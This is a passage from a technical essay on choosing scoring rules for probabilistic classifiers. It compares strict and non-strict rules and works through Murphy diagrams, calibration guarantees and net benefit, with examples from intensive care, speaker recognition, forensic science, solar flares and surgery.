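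This is the log score of the clipped output, minus the loss a perfect classifier would still have after clipping, rescaled so that it can be read as an error rate. Because each case has its own loss, an evaluator can resample the cases to get a confidence interval.

Suppose the prevalence in the scan example is between 0.5% and 5%. The average error rate is then 1.08% for the right classifier, 1.35% for the underconfident one and 4.22% for the overconfident one, compared with 1.97% for flagging nobody. The underconfident classifier was useless at 1% prevalence, but it has some value over this range because it flags people with a strong sign once prevalence passes 2%.

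The score is non-strict because all original outputs below 0.95 score the same, as do all those above 0.995. This does no harm while the prevalence stays within the bounds, so a bounded range of priors weakens the case for strictness, just as a bounded range of costs does. But if an epidemic raises the prevalence to 30%, the cutoff falls to 0.7, and outputs on either side of it score the same.

Flores and colleagues extend the formula to unequal costs by averaging net benefit, a measure from medical decision-making that expresses performance in units of correctly treated patients. The multiplier in their main theorem is twice as large as it should be. For cost threshold $c$, it should be $1/((1-c)\Lambda)$. When costs are equal, their version of net benefit equals accuracy, so the printed formula would give a perfect classifier an average accuracy of 2 instead of 1. The error doesn't affect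 rankings, because it doubles every classifier's score.

### The intensive-care example

Flores and colleagues apply their method to APACHE IV's predictions of death in hospital, using data from the public part of the eICU database. APACHE IV is a severity score for intensive-care patients. Accuracy and AUC were higher for Black patients than for white patients, but the bounded score was worse.

APACHE IV's raw accuracy was higher for Black patients than for white patients. To find out why, Flores and colleagues compared the two groups at equal death rates, across the range between their actual rates. The predictions were less accurate for Black patients at every rate in that range, so the higher raw accuracy came entirely from the difference in death rates. They then recalibrated the predictions within each group to separate discrimination from calibration. APACHE IV discriminated better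 among Black patients but was badly miscalibrated for them, while miscalibration barely reduced accuracy for white patients. Because both effects were in the same units, they could see that the miscalibration outweighed the better discrimination.

The example illustrates the method but is not evidence of a real disparity. About 10% of the patients died and about 10% were Black, so only around 1% of the records would be deaths of Black patients. The gap between the groups was well within the 95% confidence interval, and Flores and colleagues write that "we can't really conclude anything" from the public data. In the full dataset, prediction quality was similar for both groups.

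Label shift also may not apply here. Flores and colleagues assume that the class causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. They exclude problems in which the inputs cause the outcome, and death in hospital seems to be one of these, since a patient's condition on admission precedes the death.

### Speaker recognition

A speaker recognition system compares two recordings to determine whether the same person is speaking in both. Its developer often doesn't know the prior probability of a match or how harmful each type of error will be. A bank checking callers' identities expects most callers to be genuine, while an investigator searching thousands of calls for one suspect expects almost none to match.

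The field's solution is to leave the prior out of the output. The system reports the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and each user adds their own prior log-odds. As *The PAV algorithm optimizes binary proper scoring rules* (2013) explains, the prior is then needed only at the end, to apply Bayes' rule. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has evaluated speaker recognition systems since 1996, adopted this format in 2012. According to *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* (2013), that was the first year entrants did not have to submit hard decisions.

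Brümmer and du Preez (2006) proposed a strict score for such outputs, the log-likelihood-ratio cost:

$$C_{\mathrm{llr}}=\frac12\left[\frac1{N_1}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\log_2\!\left(1+\frac1{\mathrm{LR}_i}\right)+\frac1{N_0}\sum_{i:\,y_i=0}\log_2\left(1+\mathrm{LR}_i\right)\right].$$

Here $\mathrm{LR}_i$ is the system's likelihood ratio for pair $i$, and $N_1$ and $N_0$ are the numbers of same-speaker and different-speaker pairs. At even prior odds, a likelihood ratio corresponds to the probability $\mathrm{LR}/(1+\mathrm{LR})$, so $C_{\mathrm{llr}}$ is the base-2 log score on a balanced test set. A system that always gives a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning that the recordings provide no evidence either way, has a $C_{\mathrm{llr}}$ of 1. Brümmer and du Preez interpret $C_{\mathrm{llr}}$ as an expected loss over a range of applications.

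Brümmer and Doddington (2013), in *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules*, show that each user's prior and costs combine into one threshold on the likelihood ratio. Any mixture of users can therefore be described by one weighting of those thresholds, so letting the prior vary along with the costs doesn't require a second average.

NIST ranks systems differently. Its latest evaluation was in 2024, according to Odyssey 2026 (2026), a speaker-recognition workshop. The plan, NIST (2024), gives both errors a cost of 1 and sets the prior of a same-speaker pair at 1% and then at 0.5%. The system accepts a pair if its likelihood ratio exceeds $\beta$, which is 99 for the first prior and 199 for the second. The detection cost is the average over the two settings of

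$$P_{\mathrm{miss}}+\beta\,P_{\mathrm{FA}},$$

where $P_{\mathrm{miss}}$ is the share of same-speaker pairs that the system rejects and $P_{\mathrm{FA}}$ the share of different-speaker pairs that it accepts. Rejecting every pair costs 1. The first setting is exactly the shift from 50% to 1% with equal costs, and the detection cost as a whole is non-strict because it tests only two thresholds.

We can reuse the scan example to compare the two measures by replacing the signs of disease with strong, weak or no resemblance between voices. The table adds a fourth system that outputs a likelihood ratio of 4 when there is no resemblance.

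| System | LR, strong | LR, weak | LR, none | Detection cost | $C_{\mathrm{llr}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Right** | 500 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| Overconfident | 500 | 249 | 0.10 | 6.21 | 0.40 |
| Underconfident | 49 | 10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Wrong about non-matches | 500 | 10 | 4 | 0.65 | 1.23 |

The detection cost is more sensitive than $C_{\mathrm{llr}}$ to errors near its two thresholds. It shows that the underconfident system is useless at these settings, while $C_{\mathrm{llr}}$ is nearly the same for that system and the right one. But the detection cost is equal for the fourth system and the right one, because 4 and 0.10 are both far below the threshold of 99. A user with even prior odds and equal costs who relied on the fourth system would accept every pair and be wrong half the time. The fourth system's $C_{\mathrm{llr}}$ of 1.23 is worse than that of a system that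 ignores the recordings.

The choice of thresholds also matters when developers calibrate a system. Brümmer and Doddington converted one recognizer's raw scores to log-likelihood ratios by scaling and shifting them. They fitted the scale and shift with several strict rules and tested the results on about 80 million pairs from NIST's 2012 evaluation, which used likelihood-ratio thresholds of about 99 and 1,000. Rules that put more weight on high thresholds, including a version of the Brier score, gave a lower detection cost than the log score, but the log score's conversion was more accurate at low thresholds. A scale and a shift can't make the outputs accurate at every threshold, so the choice of rule determined where they were most accurate. Brümmer and Doddington warn that the result may not hold for other recognizers, smaller calibration sets or other thresholds.

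Some competitions don't test the numerical values of likelihood ratios. The *TidyVoice 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2026), for a contest on recognizing speakers across languages, ranks systems by equal error rate, which is the error rate at the cutoff where misses and false alarms are equally frequent. Its second measure is the lowest detection cost over all cutoffs. Both measures use the true labels to set the cutoff, so multiplying every likelihood ratio by 1,000 wouldn't change the ranking.

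### Forensic science

A forensic examiner has a stronger reason to leave out the prior, because the court decides how likely the suspect was to be the source before the examination. Boonstra and colleagues show that if the court's prior odds are $r$ and the costs require posterior odds of at least $\gamma$, the evidence must have a likelihood ratio of at least $\gamma/r$. With $\gamma=100$, prior odds of 1 to 10 require a likelihood ratio of 1,000, and prior odds of 1 to 1,000 require 100,000, so the examiner's software has to be reliable at both thresholds.

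van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues (2024), in *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science*, reviewed 136 publications on automated or partly automated systems that output likelihood ratios. They found that 80 reported $C_{\mathrm{llr}}$, but practice varied widely by field. The share was 93% in speaker recognition and 81% for materials such as glass and paint, while no publication on DNA analysis reported it.

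Reported $C_{\mathrm{llr}}$ values are hard to compare because studies use different datasets. In speaker recognition they ranged from 0.0002 to 0.98. van Lierop and colleagues hoped to establish what counts as a good value, but they found no clear pattern and called for public benchmarks. They also question whether $C_{\mathrm{llr}}$ should treat evidence that wrongly points to a suspect the same as evidence that wrongly points away. One remedy they describe is to plot the log score against the prior odds, which shows the odds at which a system helps or misleads.

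### When the inputs change too

All these methods assume that the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. Suppose the clinic in the scan example buys a new scanner that produces more artefacts, so that a strong sign appears in 2% of healthy people instead of 0.1%. At 1% prevalence, the correct probability of disease given a strong sign is now 0.20, but the corrected output is still 0.83. The classifier that had the best possible log score on the old data now has an error rate of 2.5%, compared with 1% for flagging nobody. This problem could not have been detected by scoring the classifier on the old data, with either a strict or a non-strict rule.

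Ferrer and Ramos note that calibration seems to degrade more than discrimination when the data change in such ways. A classifier used in a new hospital may still rank cases well but give wrong probabilities.

The odds correction can make forecasts worse. Flores and colleagues point out that in weather forecasting, today's conditions lead to tomorrow's rain. If wet weather patterns become more common, it rains more often, but a pattern that brought rain 70% of the time may still do so. A 70% forecast would then still be right, and raising it because rain is more frequent would make it wrong. We can't tell from the overall frequency of rain which kind of change has occurred. The surest check is to score the classifier on labelled cases from the new setting.

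## Does a good strict score guarantee good decisions for every user?

A good strict score does not guarantee good decisions for every user. A strict rule gives the right probabilities the best expected score, but real classifiers rarely output exactly those probabilities, so evaluators have to rank imperfect classifiers. Different strict rules can rank the same classifiers differently. Even when the rankings match, the classifier with the better score can be worse for some users, because a strict score is an average over users with different cost thresholds, and gains for some can outweigh losses for others.

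### Why strict rules disagree

In the earlier example with a right probability of 0.7, predictions of 0.5 and 0.9 tie on the Brier score, while the log score prefers 0.5. The spherical score prefers 0.9, with an expected loss of −0.729 compared with −0.707. Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, proves that this pattern is general for two classes. If two predictions miss the right probability by the same amount in opposite directions, the Brier score is indifferent, the log score prefers the less certain prediction and the spherical score prefers the more certain one. (When the right probability is exactly 0.5, the two are equally certain and all three rules tie.)

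The threshold weightings explain why. Predicting 0.5 harms users with thresholds between 0.5 and 0.7, while predicting 0.9 harms users with thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9. The Brier score gives both groups the same weight. The log score's weight rises from 2.1 at a threshold of 0.6 to 3.1 at 0.8, so it penalizes predicting 0.9 more than predicting 0.5. The spherical score's weight falls from 1.33 to 0.89 over the same interval.

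If the errors differ in size, the Brier and log scores can rank two predictions in opposite orders. When the true probability is 0.7, the Brier score ranks 0.88 above 0.5 because 0.88 is closer to 0.7, but the log score ranks 0.5 higher. With 0.5 as the other prediction, the rankings differ whenever the overconfident prediction is between about 0.858 and 0.9.

Such reversals also appear in test results. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one language model to forecast news events, rewarding each copy with a different strict rule. On 965 test questions, the copy trained on the log score had the better log score (0.513 vs. 0.519), and the copy trained on the Brier score had the better Brier score (0.1648 vs. 0.1653). These gaps are tiny, and when Turtel and colleagues retrained these two copies with other random seeds,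 small differences in the overall scores depended on the seed. *ScoringBench* (2026), a leaderboard for models that predict continuous quantities from tables of data, also reports that rankings depend on the scoring rule.

### A better Brier score and worse decisions

Kleinberg and colleagues show by example that a forecaster can have a better Brier score than a constant forecast and still be unsafe for some users to follow. In their example, an event happens in half of all rounds. The forecaster always gives a probability of 0 or 1 and is right 80% of the time, whether or not the event happens. Each wrong forecast scores 1 and each right one scores 0, so the average Brier score is 0.20. Lower is better, so this beats always forecasting 0.5, which scores 0.25.

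A user might have to bet for or against the event in each round. Betting for it wins 0.9 if it happens and loses 0.1 if it doesn't. Betting against it loses 0.9 if it happens and wins 0.1 if it doesn't. This user should bet for the event whenever its probability is above 0.1.

With the constant forecast, the user always bets on the event and earns $0.5\times0.9-0.5\times0.1=0.4$ per round. With the 0-or-1 forecaster, they bet as the forecast suggests and earn

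$$0.4\times0.9-0.1\times0.9+0.4\times0.1-0.1\times0.1=0.3 .$$

The user is worse off with the forecaster who has the better Brier score. When this forecaster gives a probability of 0, the event still happens 20% of the time. Because 20% is above the user's threshold, they should bet on the event, but if they follow the forecast they will bet against it.

The log score would rule out this forecaster, since a single wrong forecast of 0 or 1 makes the score infinite. But a forecaster who says 0.05 and 0.95 instead, and is right just as often, still beats the constant forecast, with an expected log score of 0.640 compared with 0.693. The user with a threshold of 0.1 makes the same bets as before and still earns only 0.3.

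Kleinberg and colleagues prove that every bounded proper rule has this problem. For any such rule, they construct a forecaster that does as well as the constant forecast under that rule but clearly worse under another proper rule. The forecaster again predicts only 0 or 1. Its loss rises steadily with its error rate, so at some error rate it ties with the constant forecast. For the Brier score, that rate is 25%.

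Kleinberg and colleagues cut off the top of Savage's curve to get a rule that treats forecasts of 0 and 1 exactly as before but gives the constant forecast a lower loss. For the Brier score, one can replace $p(1-p)$ with the smaller of $p(1-p)$ and 0.09. The constant forecast's loss then falls from 0.25 to 0.09, while the 0-or-1 forecaster's loss stays at 0.25. The new rule puts weight only on thresholds up to 0.1 and from 0.9 upwards, so it represents users for whom one kind of error is at least nine times as bad as the other.

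*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) scores language models on prediction market events by both the Brier score and the money they would make from betting. For each event, a simulated bettor spends $1 on "yes" if the model's probability is at least the market price, and on "no" otherwise, so the price acts as a cost threshold.

Suppose the price of "yes" is 0.50 and the right probability is 0.60. A forecast of 0.45 is fairly accurate, but a trader who follows it buys "no", for an expected return of $0.4/0.5=0.80$ per dollar. A forecast of 0.95 has a much worse expected Brier score, but a trader who follows it buys "yes", for an expected return of $0.6/0.5=1.20$ per dollar.

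In the results, Grok-4 had a better (lower) Brier score than Claude Sonnet 4 (0.189 vs. 0.194) but a lower average return (0.864 vs. 0.909), and both models lost money on average. The confidence intervals overlap on both measures, so this is only weak evidence that the two measures rank the models differently.

### Murphy diagrams

An evaluator can plot the mean elementary score at every threshold instead of reporting only a single average. The plot is called a Murphy curve, and a Murphy diagram shows the curves of competing classifiers together. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) introduced the name because the plots resemble diagrams that Allan Murphy had used to show the value of weather forecasts. According to *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, machine-learning researchers had already proposed the same plot in 2011 as the "Brier curve".

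The height of the curve at 0.5 is the error rate, and the area under the curve is the Brier score. The table shows points on the curves for the betting example. It adds a third forecaster, who says 0.2 and 0.8 where one of the original two says 0 and 1.

| Cost threshold | Says 0 or 1 | Always says 0.5 | Says 0.2 or 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
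| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Area under the curve (Brier score) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

The 0-or-1 forecaster's curve is flat, and the constant forecast's curve is tent-shaped. They cross at 0.2 and 0.8. Users with thresholds between those points do better with the 0-or-1 forecaster, and everyone else does better with the constant forecast. The 0-or-1 forecaster has the better Brier score because its total advantage between the crossing points is larger than its total disadvantage outside them.

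The third forecaster's curve is never above either of the others. One classifier dominates another when its curve is never higher, and it is then at least as good under every proper rule. This follows from Schervish's theorem, because every proper rule for two classes scores a classifier by a weighted average of the heights of its curve. An evaluator who finds dominance doesn't need to choose a scoring rule or know anything about the users to compare the two classifiers.

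Dominance is rare, according to *Elicitability and Identifiability of Systemic Risk Measures* (2019), which cites a result by Andrew Patton that two misspecified forecasts generally rank differently under different scoring functions. In the simulated weather forecasts of *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*, the system that makes the best use of the available information dominates all its rivals. The rivals are harder to rank against each other. For users with thresholds around 20%, a system that adds random noise to the right probabilities beats two whose probabilities are systematically too high or too low.

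Which of two classifiers is better can depend on the decision threshold even when both are perfectly calibrated. Suppose half of all patients have a disease. Test C outputs 0 for a quarter of patients and 2/3 for the rest, while test D outputs 1 for a quarter and 1/3 for the rest. Both are perfectly calibrated, and they have the same Brier score, log score, error rate and AUC, so a user can't choose between them on those measures. But C can rule the disease out, while D can confirm it. C is better at a threshold of 0.2, where its elementary score is 0.10 and D's is 0.20. At a threshold of 0.8, the scores are reversed.

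If two classifiers are calibrated, their curves in the Murphy diagram cross only because of differences in discrimination. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* proves that these curves cross exactly as often as the classifiers' ROC curves, which plot the share of positives caught against the share of negatives wrongly flagged. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) proves a similar result for Lorenz curves, which economists use to show inequality.

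### Four forecasts of solar flares

*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* applies the diagram to forecasts of whether the Sun will produce a flare of at least class C1.0 within the next day. The forecasts cover 2016 and 2017 and come from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the Royal Observatory of Belgium (SIDC), the Korean Space Weather Agency (ASSA) and Trinity College Dublin (MCSTAT). The last row of the table is a constant forecast equal to the overall frequency of flares in the test data.

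| Forecast | Brier score | Log score | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOAA | 0.144 | 0.449 | 0.205 |
| SIDC | 0.172 | 0.515 | 0.263 |
| ASSA | 0.184 | infinite | 0.273 |
| MCSTAT | 0.193 | 0.587 | 0.275 |
| Constant | 0.211 | 0.614 | 0.303 |

NOAA is the easy choice. It has the best result in every column, and its Murphy curve dominates ASSA's and lies below SIDC's at nearly every threshold.

ASSA and MCSTAT are harder to rank. ASSA has the better Brier score, but its log score is infinite because it gave zero probability to an outcome that occurred. One such forecast puts it last, so we can learn little from the log score here about ASSA's quality on other days. The two have nearly the same error rate.

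*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* finds that MCSTAT's Murphy curve is lower at thresholds up to about 0.3 and ASSA's is lower above 0.5. A satellite operator for whom a missed flare is nine times as bad as a false alarm has a threshold of 0.1 and should use MCSTAT. A user for whom false alarms are worse than missed flares should use ASSA.

ASSA is well calibrated but is the worst of the four forecasts at separating flare days from quiet days. MCSTAT separates them better but is the worst calibrated. Recalibration would lower MCSTAT's Brier score from 0.193 to 0.159 and ASSA's from 0.184 to 0.177, which reverses their order. These figures are optimistic because the recalibration was fitted to the test data, but they suggest that a user who can recalibrate should prefer MCSTAT.

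Murphy curves from real data are estimates, so a small crossing may be due to chance. At a given threshold, two classifiers differ only on cases that they place on opposite sides of it, and there may be few of these. *Murphy Diagrams* (2017), which deals with forecasts of financial risk, proposes statistical tests for dominance. It also points out that the method's main limitation is that it can't rank classifiers whose curves cross. An evaluator who needs a single winner then has to decide which thresholds matter.

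### How calibration protects users

Although no bounded proper rule can guarantee that every user will do at least as well as with the constant forecast, good calibration comes close. Kleinberg and colleagues define a user's regret as the extra payoff they would have received by following a constant forecast equal to the event's overall frequency. They prove that if payoffs lie between −1 and 1, then for every user

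$$\text{average regret}\;\le\;4\times\text{calibration error},$$

where the calibration error is the expected calibration error with a separate bin for each distinct forecast.

To see why, take all the cases with forecast $q$ and let $r$ be the frequency observed among them. No single action does better on those cases than the best response to $r$. A user who responds to $q$ instead loses at most $4|q-r|$, because bounded payoffs limit how fast an action's expected payoff can change with the probability. The constant forecast leads to a single action on those cases, so it can't beat the best response to $r$. Averaging over all forecasts gives the bound.

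The bound can be loose. The 0-or-1 forecaster has a calibration error of 0.2, so the bound is 0.8, while the bettor's regret is 0.1. Calibration error can also be large when no user has any regret. Suppose a forecaster always says 0.5 for an event that happens half the time, and then moves every forecast towards the actual outcome by a different tiny amount. Each forecast is now unique, so the observed frequency for each is 0 or 1, and the calibration error rises from 0 to almost 0.5 even though no user is worse off.

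### U-calibration

Kleinberg and colleagues therefore propose measuring the U-calibration error (U stands for "unknown agent"), which is the largest regret across all proper rules with losses between −1 and 1. If it is close to zero, no user with bounded payoffs does much worse with the classifier than with the constant forecast.

For two classes, an evaluator can estimate the U-calibration error from the Murphy diagram. The error is between one and two times the greatest height by which the classifier's curve rises above the constant forecast's curve. For the 0-or-1 forecaster, this height approaches 0.2 as the threshold nears 0 or 1, so the error is between 0.2 and 0.4.

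Kleinberg and colleagues also show how to keep this error low when forecasting events in sequence, even if an opponent chooses the outcomes. Their forecaster draws each forecast at random from a distribution centred on the frequency of the event so far. After $T$ rounds, the expected total regret of the worst-off user is at most proportional to $\sqrt T$, so the average regret per round shrinks to zero. The forecasts must be random because an opponent who knew each one in advance could make the event happen whenever the forecast was below 0.5 and prevent it otherwise. No method can guarantee such slow growth for calibration error, which in the worst case grows at least as fast as $T^{0.528}$.

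*Optimal Multiclass U-Calibration Error and Beyond* (Luo, Senapati and Sharan, 2024) proves that with $K$ classes, the lowest achievable regret grows in proportion to $\sqrt{KT}$. For more than two classes, regret here means the highest expected regret under any one rule. The paper also shows that forecasting the class frequencies observed so far keeps regret proportional to $\log T$ under smooth rules such as the Brier score, but the same strategy can have regret proportional to $T$ under at least one bounded proper rule.

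A low U-calibration error is a modest guarantee because the constant forecast is a weak baseline. Classifier B predicts 0.4 and 0.6 for two groups whose correct probabilities are 0.02 and 0.8. It is never worse than the constant forecast, so its U-calibration error is zero. But users with thresholds just below 0.4 have an average elementary score about 0.38 higher than they would have after recalibration.

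### Measuring what users lose from miscalibration

*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) proposes a measure that does detect B's fault. This measure, calibration decision loss, is the largest gain in average payoff that any user with payoffs between 0 and 1 could get from recalibration. It is zero only for a calibrated classifier and is at most twice the calibration error. Like calibration error, it is unsuitable for ranking classifiers.

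It is also hard to estimate. Suppose a calibrated classifier's outputs are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, and a user's loss is the Brier score. Every output in a test set is different, so with hindsight the user could replace each one with the recorded outcome and cut the average loss by at least 1/9, however large the test set. The user would therefore appear to lose by trusting the outputs, even though they are perfectly calibrated.

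*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns this example into an impossibility result about swap regret. Swap regret is the amount a user could have gained by consistently replacing each action with another, such as not treating whenever the forecast led them to treat. No measure can both limit the swap regret of every user who acts on the exact forecasts and approach zero as the sample from a calibrated classifier grows.

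They solve this by changing how users respond to forecasts. If users round a forecast before acting on it, many cases share the same rounded value, and we can estimate from the test data how often the event happens among them. Even a binned calibration error then gives a valid guarantee. With about $T^{1/3}$ bins for $T$ test cases, its expected value for a calibrated classifier shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/3}$. Bairaktari and colleagues propose a measure with softer bins that shrinks faster, at close to the best possible rate. The guarantee covers every decision with bounded payoffs, but only for users who coarsen the forecasts as prescribed.

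## When is a non-strict rule the better choice?

A strict score is a weighted average of the losses at every possible cost threshold. If the classifier will only ever have one user, nearly all of the weight goes to thresholds that nobody uses. A non-strict rule can put all the weight on that user's threshold. This makes sense when the error costs and class frequencies are known and stable, the outputs serve a single decision, and none of the available classifiers gives the correct probability for every input.

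The choice of rule matters because real candidates are wrong in different places. If one candidate gave the right probabilities, no rival with the same inputs could have a lower expected loss under any proper rule, so the choice would hardly matter. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2026) repeats an example in which an event has a probability of 10%, one model predicts 0, and another predicts 25%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.100 and 0.1125, so the Brier score favors the model that rules the event out. But a doctor with a cost threshold of 5% should treat this patient, because the true probability is above the threshold. The expected elementary score at that threshold is $0.1\times1.9=0.19$ for the prediction of 0 and $0.9\times0.1=0.09$ for the prediction of 25%, so it favors the second model.

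### Net benefit

Medical researchers usually evaluate a classifier at one threshold by its net benefit, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006. Let $TP$ and $FP$ be the numbers of true and false positives among $N$ patients when the user acts on every probability above $\theta$. Then

$$\mathrm{NB}(\theta)=\frac{TP}{N}-\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\,\frac{FP}{N}.$$

The factor $\theta/(1-\theta)$ converts false positives into units of true positives. At a threshold of 10%, it is 1/9, so nine unnecessary treatments cancel out one necessary treatment.

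*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) evaluates ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use this estimate to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Of the 894 women in the test data, 434 had a malignant tumour. At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX flagged 414 of these 434 women and 164 women with benign tumours, so its net benefit was $(414-164/9)/894=0.443$. Advanced surgery for everyone would have had a net benefit of 0.428, and advanced surgery for no one has a net benefit of 0 by definition.

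Net benefit is the elementary score in other units. Let $\pi$ be the share of positive cases and $FN$ the number of misses, so that $TP/N=\pi-FN/N$. Substituting this gives

$$\mathrm{NB}(\theta)=\pi-\left[\frac{FN}{N}+\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\frac{FP}{N}\right]=\pi-\frac{\bar S_\theta}{2(1-\theta)},$$

where $\bar S_\theta$ is the average elementary score. For ADNEX, $\bar S_{0.1}$ is 0.077, and $0.485-0.077/1.8$ is again 0.443. On a given dataset, $\pi$ and $2(1-\theta)$ are the same for every classifier, so the one with the highest net benefit is always the one with the lowest elementary score. Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024), in *Weighted Brier Score*, derive the same relation and show that a version of net benefit for clinics that treat everyone by default also gives the same ranking.

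Net benefit is therefore proper but not strict, which Van Calster and colleagues call "semi-proper". A difference between the true and predicted probabilities lowers net benefit only when they are on opposite sides of the threshold. Medical researchers sometimes get this wrong. For example, Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) write in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* that any difference lowers net benefit.

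A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, usually alongside curves for treating everyone and treating no one. It contains the same information as a Murphy curve, but is turned upside down and rescaled at each threshold. Clinicians from several countries gave Van Calster and colleagues a threshold range of 5% to 40% for the ADNEX model, which had a higher net benefit than both default policies throughout that range.

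The ADNEX data also show that a strict score can improve when one particular user would barely benefit. The model underestimated risk, and there were 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted. Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated it on the same data, and its Brier score fell from 0.133 to 0.118. At the 10% threshold, recalibration led to advanced surgery for another 13 women with malignant tumours and another 105 with benign ones. This threshold treats surgery on one malignant tumour as worth nine unnecessary operations, so the gain only slightly outweighed the harm, and net benefit rose only from 0.443 to 0.444. Accuracy, which is improper at this cutoff, fell from 79% to 69% because it gives the 105 extra errors the same weight as missed malignant tumours.

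### Where the Brier score picks the wrong test

Assel and colleagues argue that clinics shouldn't use the Brier score to choose a test or model. They consider a disease that is present in 20% of patients, fatal if missed and easy to cure with a fairly harmless treatment, so low thresholds are appropriate. They compare two yes-or-no tests, the two default policies and four versions of a risk model that rank patients identically and differ only in calibration. They calculated the values below from formulas and checked them by simulation.

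| Test, model or policy | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 10% | Net benefit at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive test (catches 95% of cases, clears 50% of healthy people) | 0.410 | 0.169 | 0.146 | 0.090 |
| Specific test (catches 50%, clears 95%) | 0.140 | 0.098 | 0.096 | 0.090 |
| Well-calibrated model | 0.139 | 0.160 | 0.124 | 0.072 |
| Model that overestimates risk | 0.171 | 0.158 | 0.116 | 0.042 |
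| Model that underestimates risk | 0.154 | 0.148 | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Model that severely underestimates risk | 0.176 | 0.092 | 0.037 | 0.008 |
| Treat everyone | 0.800 | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0 |
| Treat no one | 0.200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The specific test has a much better Brier score than the sensitive one, although it misses half the cases of a fatal disease. The two tests have equal elementary scores at a threshold of 20%, with the sensitive test better below it and the specific test better above. Four fifths of the Brier score's weight is on thresholds above 20%, which nobody uses for this disease. For the same reason, the model that underestimates risk has a better Brier score than the one that overestimates it, but a lower net benefit at all three thresholds.

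Part of the contrast comes from treating decisions as forecasts. "Treat everyone" scores 0.800 because Assel and colleagues enter it as a forecast of 100% for every patient. A constant forecast of 20% would also lead a doctor with a threshold of 5% or 10% to treat everyone, and its Brier score is 0.16. The yes-or-no tests have a similar problem because their results are scored as forecasts of 0 and 1. Assel and colleagues therefore also score the tests using the actual frequency of disease among patients with each result as the forecast. This narrows the gap, but the objection still holds because the specific test still scores better, at 0.117 against 0.139.

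The problem also arises with common diseases. If 70% of patients have the disease and unnecessary treatment is very harmful, the test that clears more healthy people is preferable, but the Brier score can favour the other one. Assel and colleagues cite a real example, a fertility study that selected its prognostic models by Brier score and then recommended them for choosing drug doses.

Their conclusion is narrower than their title might suggest. They write that they "are not making a general argument against the Brier score" and say they use it themselves early in model development.

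### Averaging over plausible thresholds only

Measuring net benefit at a single threshold requires choosing that threshold, and clinicians often disagree about it. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* accepts the complaint about implausible thresholds and proposes averaging over the plausible ones. Flores and colleagues use the same approach for a range of class frequencies.

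Suppose thresholds are spread evenly between $a$ and $b$. Let $\hat q$ again be the clipped prediction, moved to the nearer end if it lies outside this range. The two integrals that gave the ordinary Brier score, for $y=0$ and $y=1$, now cover only the thresholds from $a$ to $b$:

$$\int_a^{\hat q}2\theta\,d\theta=\hat q^2-a^2,\qquad \int_{\hat q}^{b}2(1-\theta)\,d\theta=(1-\hat q)^2-(1-b)^2 .$$

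Dividing by the width of the range turns these totals into averages:

$$S_{[a,b]}(q,y)=\frac{1}{b-a}\begin{cases}\hat q^2-a^2 & \text{if } y=0\\ (1-\hat q)^2-(1-b)^2 & \text{if } y=1.\end{cases}$$

This bounded-threshold score is the difference between the Brier score of the clipped prediction and that of a perfect forecast clipped the same way, divided by $b-a$. With $a=0$ and $b=1$, it is the ordinary Brier score.

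This score is proper because it is a mixture of elementary scores, and non-strict because thresholds outside the range have no weight. With bounds of 0.05 and 0.2, predictions of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.99 all become 0.2 and score the same. All three are optimal if the right probability is 0.5, but if it is 0.12, which lies inside the range, only 0.12 is optimal. The score therefore still rewards accurate probabilities where some user's decision depends on them.

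For the log version, spread the thresholds evenly in log-odds, so that a small step $d\theta$ has weight $d\theta/(\theta(1-\theta))$. Let $\Lambda$ be the log-odds of $b$ minus the log-odds of $a$. One factor cancels in each integral, as it did for the full log score, and the averages are

$$\frac{2}{\Lambda}\log\frac{1-a}{1-\hat q}\ \text{ if } y=0,\qquad \frac{2}{\Lambda}\log\frac{b}{\hat q}\ \text{ if } y=1 .$$

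*A Consequentialist Critique* prints both formulas with errors. The Brier version is twice as large as it should be on the paper's own scale, and the paper's unbounded theorem has the same error. The log version has the sign reversed, so as printed it would give the worst classifier the lowest loss.

*A Consequentialist Critique* tests the bounded Brier score by rerunning Assel and colleagues' comparison with a million simulated cases and thresholds from 5% to 20%. The resulting ranking is close to that of net benefit at 5%. But the rerun's risk models contain an error, because the "well calibrated" model has a worse Brier score than the underestimating one (0.17 against 0.15). That can't happen on average if the models rank patients identically and the first really is calibrated.

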